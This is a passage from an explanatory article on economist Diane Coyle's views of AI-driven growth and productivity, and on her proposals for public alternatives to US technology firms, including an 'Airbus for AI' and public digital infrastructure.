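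How long that takes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. When it is below 1, they switch so little that spending on the cheaper product falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, the change from 80% to 20% takes about 11 years, and by then the economy is about four and a half times its original size. Her argument can therefore explain why explosive growth would end, but it does not rule out such growth. The dispute is about how much of total spending AI could take over before people turned to things it cannot supply.

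*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Anthropic's research institute, uses the same elasticity of 0.5 but still gets growth of about 15% a year by 2030 in its extreme scenario. In that scenario, AI takes over one cognitive task after another, so workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% and capital owners' share rises. AI's share can grow for as long as it keeps taking over new tasks, whereas the printing press took over only one, and its share shrank as that task became cheap.

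Coyle's case is stronger if the elasticity is lower. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses work by Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic report. In one of his calculations, replacing all cognitive labour, about half of all inputs, raises GDP by only 19%. In a simple model with an elasticity of σ, making half of all inputs free multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). An elasticity of 0.2 gives the same 19% rise, while 0.5 doubles output. Spread over 15 years, a doubling means growth of 4.7% a year, far above the usual rate in rich countries.

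The Anthropic report is closer to Coyle on research than one might expect from an AI company. In all its scenarios, faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because experiments still need physical work. But Korinek and colleagues left out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, and they say the result is probably a lower bound. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Human relationships are one of their reasons, but slow adoption, scarce physical inputs, weak demand and cyberattacks could each prevent it too, so the case against explosive growth does not depend on Coyle being right about what people will want.

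Coyle compared the extreme scenario with China's rise over a quarter of a century, which understates it. China grew by about 10% a year at its fastest. An economy growing at that rate becomes 11 times as large in 25 years, but at the scenario's 15.4% it becomes 36 times as large.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

So far AI has affected GDP mainly through what companies spend on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. The accompanying stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%. Neither figure includes any gain from using AI at work. Furman thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

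In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. In Britain, Allas (2026), in *AI and growth*, found that business investment grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to mid-2026, up from 0.5% in the previous two, but could not confirm from official data that AI was responsible. Coyle complained about this gap in the statistics.

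Her 2023 argument about adoption has held up well. In November 2026, economists told Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh that companies rather than technology set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*. They described AI use as "wide but shallow". Carollo and colleagues likewise found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most American companies used AI only lightly or not at all.

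Michael Spence, who won the Nobel prize in economics, agrees that adoption matters but is more hopeful than Coyle about what it will bring. In *The Coming AI Economic Revolution* (2023), he and James Manyika of Google argued that AI could reverse the productivity slowdown if it spread widely enough.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, is more doubtful. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) describes a "verification tax", the time people spend checking AI's work. It resembles Coyle's time tax, but it usually takes up employees' time, so it does lower measured productivity. He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support workers 14% more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, and Carollo and colleagues note that newer models can complete much longer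 programming tasks, so its result is probably out of date. Checking still takes time wherever someone must answer for mistakes, as in law or medicine.

It is too early to tell from these figures whether Coyle's caution was right. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts US GDP in 2030 at 1.6% above its path without AI in the modest scenario and 32.4% above it in the extreme one. Almost all of the difference between the two appears after 2027, and the report gives no probability for either.

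## What public alternatives to the large technology companies has she proposed?

Coyle has argued since 2018 that governments should compete with large technology companies as well as regulate them. The idea came from British broadcasting, and her later proposals apply it to AI.

### A BBC for the internet

In a July 2018 Financial Times article, she called for a "public service digital corporation". The Bennett Institute for Public Policy announced the article as *We need a publicly funded rival to Facebook and Google* (2018). Her model was the BBC. Most British households pay for it through a compulsory licence fee, which raises nearly £4 billion a year. The BBC carries no advertising in Britain, and its Royal Charter obliges it to serve the public.

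A rival with a different source of income can change what a market offers. Suppose seven million viewers prefer quiz shows, three million prefer drama, and two channels are funded by advertising. If both show quizzes, each gets 3.5 million viewers. A channel that switched to drama would get only 3 million, so neither switches. The BBC, funded by the licence fee, can serve the drama audience. If it also makes a good quiz without advertising breaks, the commercial channels have to improve theirs or lose viewers. They can still afford to improve them because the BBC does not compete for advertisers' money.

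Coyle (2022) said in *Does the BBC offer a model for public service digital platforms?* that she came to appreciate this effect as a BBC trustee. British channels competed on quality, innovation and range as well as popularity. The BBC trained people for the whole industry and shared its research. She gave some of the credit to regulation, so it is hard to know how much the BBC achieved by itself. She also disclosed that her spouse had worked there for 40 years.

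She argued that advertising leads internet companies to track people and promote whatever spreads fastest. In *The Public Option* (Coyle, 2022), a philosophy paper, she wrote that tougher regulation would leave this business model in place, but a public competitor could make companies compete on something else. She did not object to advertising as long as another business model operated alongside it. She left open how the public would pay for such a competitor, though she mentioned a household tax or a charge on devices as possible replacements for the BBC's licence fee.

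The BBC model suits AI better than social networks, because the network effect would keep many users on Facebook. A public search engine or chatbot would not have this problem.

### From a CERN for AI to public payment systems

Coyle first applied the idea to AI in February 2023, in the column about ChatGPT and monopoly. She suggested that democratic governments could set up a joint body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to develop ways of preventing fakery, trolling and other harms. Alternatively, they could fund a competitor with a different business model. She gave no budget for either and did not say who would run them. Only the competitor would put commercial pressure on OpenAI, because a laboratory that develops safeguards would not compete for customers.

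In a February 2024 column, which Social Europe published as *Sharing the technology wealth*, Coyle urged governments to invest in digital public infrastructure, the systems for identification, payments and data exchange on which other services depend. She wanted these systems built on open standards. Governments already used them to deliver public services, and Coyle wanted businesses and citizens to use them to deal with one another too. For example, a publicly owned payment system could handle transactions between companies in different countries.

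A small company could then take payments and check customers' identities without depending on a large platform. This would lower one barrier to entry but would not provide a rival search engine or AI model. Coyle also thought the infrastructure would help governments collect the tax on digital advertising that the economist Paul Romer had proposed.

### An Airbus for AI

Her most detailed plan is for an AI company modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. She presented it in May 2025 in a column that Social Europe published as *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure*. After Donald Trump returned to the White House, Coyle thought Europe could no longer rely on American companies whose first priority was staying on good terms with their own government. She had worked out the plan in a policy brief with Joshua Tan and Brandon Jackson of Metagov, a research group that studies online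 governance. The August version, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), has a fourth author, the independent researcher Robin Berjon.

In the 1960s several European countries built airliners, but none of their manufacturers was large enough to compete with Boeing. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. Governments helped pay for developing the aircraft and committed in advance to buying them. They also divided the work, with France taking avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Each government could point to jobs at home, while Airbus sold a single range of aircraft on a continental scale. Airbus delivered its first A300 in 1974 but did not overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003.

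Tan and colleagues see the same fragmentation in AI. A government that spends $30 million on a model or $500 million on a data centre cannot match the leading companies, and public laboratories have produced models that hardly anyone uses. Private companies with state backing struggle too. In mid-2025 the chatbot from the French company Mistral had less than 4% of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide.

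Coyle and her co-authors propose a Public AI Company that would combine the existing efforts of countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK. Each country would choose a national member, either a private company like Mistral or a public laboratory like Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The central company would coordinate the training of foundation models, pool compute and expertise, and sell the results as one product. The national members would adapt the models to local languages, run them in local data centres and own their versions, much as national airlines own the Airbus planes they fly.

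Governments could buy shares in the company, promise to use its models in public services, or give members access to public computers and datasets. Managers would make commercial decisions, and no country would have a permanent quota of the work. If the company missed its milestones, governments would close it down in an orderly way. The proposal leaves the legal form open. It could be a merger like Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, or a looser federation.

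Coyle and her co-authors say that work on a public AI supplier could start without high-level political approval. Ten people and two laboratories could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using 100,000 chip-hours that would cost about $150,000, not counting salaries. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 700 times as much computing, so the first stage would show whether customers want a public supplier, but not whether one could train a leading model. The proposal mentions a cost of $2 billion for such a model but gives no budget or completion date for the company as a whole.

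### Where aircraft and AI differ

Airbus built versions of the A300 for more than 30 years, which gave it a long time to recover the development cost. An AI model may have only months before something better replaces it or an open-weight model catches up. Unlike a delayed aircraft, which may still find buyers, a delayed model may be worth almost nothing. Governments would have to keep paying for new models until sales covered the cost.

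The effect on prices is clearest in one option that Tan and colleagues describe, in which a national member operates as a public utility. A regulator would let it charge customers enough to recover its investment plus a fixed return, as regulators do for many water and electricity companies. Tan and colleagues suggest recovering the cost over two or three years because models age quickly. If a utility invests $1 billion and is allowed to earn 8% a year, its customers would pay $413 million in the first year under a three-year schedule, compared with $113 million for a pipeline on a 30-year schedule.

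Airliner makers sold to a small number of airlines, many of them state-owned, so governments could guarantee some of the demand, whereas AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people and businesses. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to help mainly on the supply side, with compute, staff and models. This weakens the part of Coyle's column that relied on purchase commitments from public institutions, although hospitals, schools and ministries would still be large customers.

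The work is also harder to divide. Factories in four countries can each build part of an aircraft, but training a large model is usually one continuous computation in one data centre or a few closely connected ones. The paper suggests that members specialise in training, testing, adaptation or daily operation. The country that did the training would probably have the most prestigious role, and the others might resent paying for it.

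### Would it be worth the money?

Coyle responds to the objection about cost by arguing that support need not be a direct subsidy, since governments are already buying computers they could share. Tan and colleagues cite more than $18 billion of public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 countries in 2024–25. But scientists need those computers too, and $18 billion is less than a fifth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned to invest in 2026. A ministry's services also get worse if it commits to buying a worse model.

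To address the US companies' lead, the authors would start with existing open models and look for products that the leaders neglect. Coyle suggested high-value industrial uses, for which the EU already had a programme. The authors also saw an opportunity because speculative money for training the most advanced models had "begun to taper". That was a poor forecast, since the largest companies' capital spending rose sharply in 2026.

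The risk of political control is harder to address. The brief names two European failures, the battery maker Northvolt, which went bankrupt, and Gaia-X, a cloud project that suffered from infighting. Commercial management and the absence of national quotas are meant to prevent a repeat. Yet the brief also calls for governments to stay committed for many years, and a government with the power to close a failing company could use it to threaten a successful one. Coyle's experience at the BBC gives some reason for concern. In 2022 she complained that governments had squeezed its finances over the years and that a minister had just threatened to abolish the licence fee. A public AI model that answers questions about politics would invite similar pressure.

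Other economists and policy writers think Europe should focus on using foreign technology. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* argues that Europe's advantage lies in integrating AI into its factories, laboratories and offices, and that it should move fast while keeping the market for foundation models competitive. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* criticises those who confuse sovereignty with making everything at home. Coyle's view of growth helps their case, because she expects the gains to come from wide adoption and changes in how companies work.

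The two approaches partly overlap. *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* conceded that removing obstacles to adoption would not be enough, and proposed using public purchasing and a redesigned digital tax to support European companies that help others use AI. The early stage of the Airbus plan, in which a public company serves existing models to local customers, would do something similar at low cost. They differ on whether to go on to train a leading model.

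Open-weight models make that step harder to justify. Tan and colleagues reply that these models are cheap but not the best, that they are expensive to run at scale, and that foreign companies still produce them. The last point mainly concerns future models. Nobody can withdraw a model that a European government has already downloaded, but its developer could stop releasing new ones. A country that wants to protect itself against this needs people who can train models, and it can keep their skills up to date without always matching the leaders.

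### Software and data as infrastructure

In July 2025, *Building infrastructure for the AI age* (Coyle, 2025) extended the argument from AI models to software and data in general. Coyle compared them with London's sewers, which the engineer Joseph Bazalgette designed in the 19th century to last 150 years. Infrastructure of this kind costs a lot to build and little to use, and it is valuable because of the activity it makes possible. Coyle thought governments short of money spent too little on software and data, while private investors often found them too risky. She expected a mix of public and private provision and left open who should pay for each part.

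Her examples were Brazil's Pix payment system, India's Aadhaar identification system and Estonia's X-Road, which lets public databases exchange information. Pix shows most clearly how public infrastructure can put pressure on private companies. Brazil's central bank launched it in 2020, made it free for individuals and required the large banks to offer it. Most people with a bank account could therefore receive money through it from the start, which overcame the network effect. American companies evidently noticed, since the US government included Brazil's electronic payment services in a trade investigation in July 2025.

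Coyle accepted that such systems would spread more slowly in Britain and the United States, where card companies are well established. The comparison with sewers also fits a technical standard for payments better than an AI model, because only the standard can last for decades.

### How risky is it to depend on US suppliers?

Coyle's second reason for public investment was sovereignty. As evidence she cited "Microsoft's decision" to suspend the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, at the request of the Trump administration. Trump had imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025. In May 2025, according to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

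Microsoft disputes this account. It told the Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It did not say in that statement who disconnected him. Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in statements about the case. It still maintains that the court made the decisions about users' access, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

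Coyle therefore stated as fact something that Microsoft disputes. Her wider point still holds, because on either account an official in Europe lost his email after a decision in Washington. Fortune reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has promised to go to court if any government orders the company to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It is unclear whether that promise would cover sanctions on one person. A European supplier might not have protected Khan either, since many European companies follow US sanctions to protect their American business.

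Another of her examples is weaker. In the Airbus column she wrote of Elon Musk's "willingness to breach Starlink contracts with European governments", but she named no contract. In March 2025 Musk had said publicly that Starlink, his satellite internet service, would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine.

Better evidence came a year later, on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes the directive as an order to halt their use by foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Customers abroad were without the models for 19 days, until Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe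 Getting AI Wrong* notes that *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published only days before the order, had such an order happening in 2029.

This supports Coyle's argument more strongly than the email case does, because the order applied to foreign customers in general, including those in allied countries. But the order was brief and affected only two models, so a European company could have switched to an older Claude model, a competitor's model or an open-weight one. The harm would be greater if such an order lasted for years or covered every leading American model.

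Nobody outside a small group can tell how likely that is. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the US government has not published its framework for advanced models, and that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. This uncertainty is itself a reason for a hospital or an army to keep an alternative ready.

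An Airbus for AI would remove only part of the dependence. Its data centres would probably still use chips from Nvidia, and Tan and colleagues worry that a foreign government could have such chips disabled remotely. They conclude that Europe and its partners need to control the whole chain of production, which would cost far more than an AI company alone. A stock of downloaded models and enough domestic computers to run them would provide much of the protection against a sudden cut-off for much less.

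### What European governments have funded

European governments have funded many parts of Coyle's plan, but mostly as separate projects. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission aimed to raise €20 billion of public and private money for up to five very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. The British government committed up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit that supports domestic companies. In November 2025 the Commission also launched RAISE, a pilot scheme that pools compute, data and researchers for science. RAISE is closer to the CERN-style body Coyle suggested in 2023 than to Airbus, though its purpose is research rather than preventing online harms.

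Spending on models has been much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European laboratories and companies building open models for the continent's languages, has a budget of €37.4 million, just over half of it from the EU. Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* also lists Spain's Alia and Germany's Teuken, and discusses how to combine these efforts in one strategy. Tan and colleagues doubt that such research groups can compete, because the groups have many research agendas, little access to capital and no single product. They make the same objection to proposals for a CERN for AI, one of Coyle's suggestions in 2023.

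Switzerland has come closest to the first stage of the Airbus plan. In September 2025 two of its federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with details of its training data. Tan's non-profit Public AI Inference Utility offered the public access to it from the start, but Apertus was far from the most capable model available at the time.
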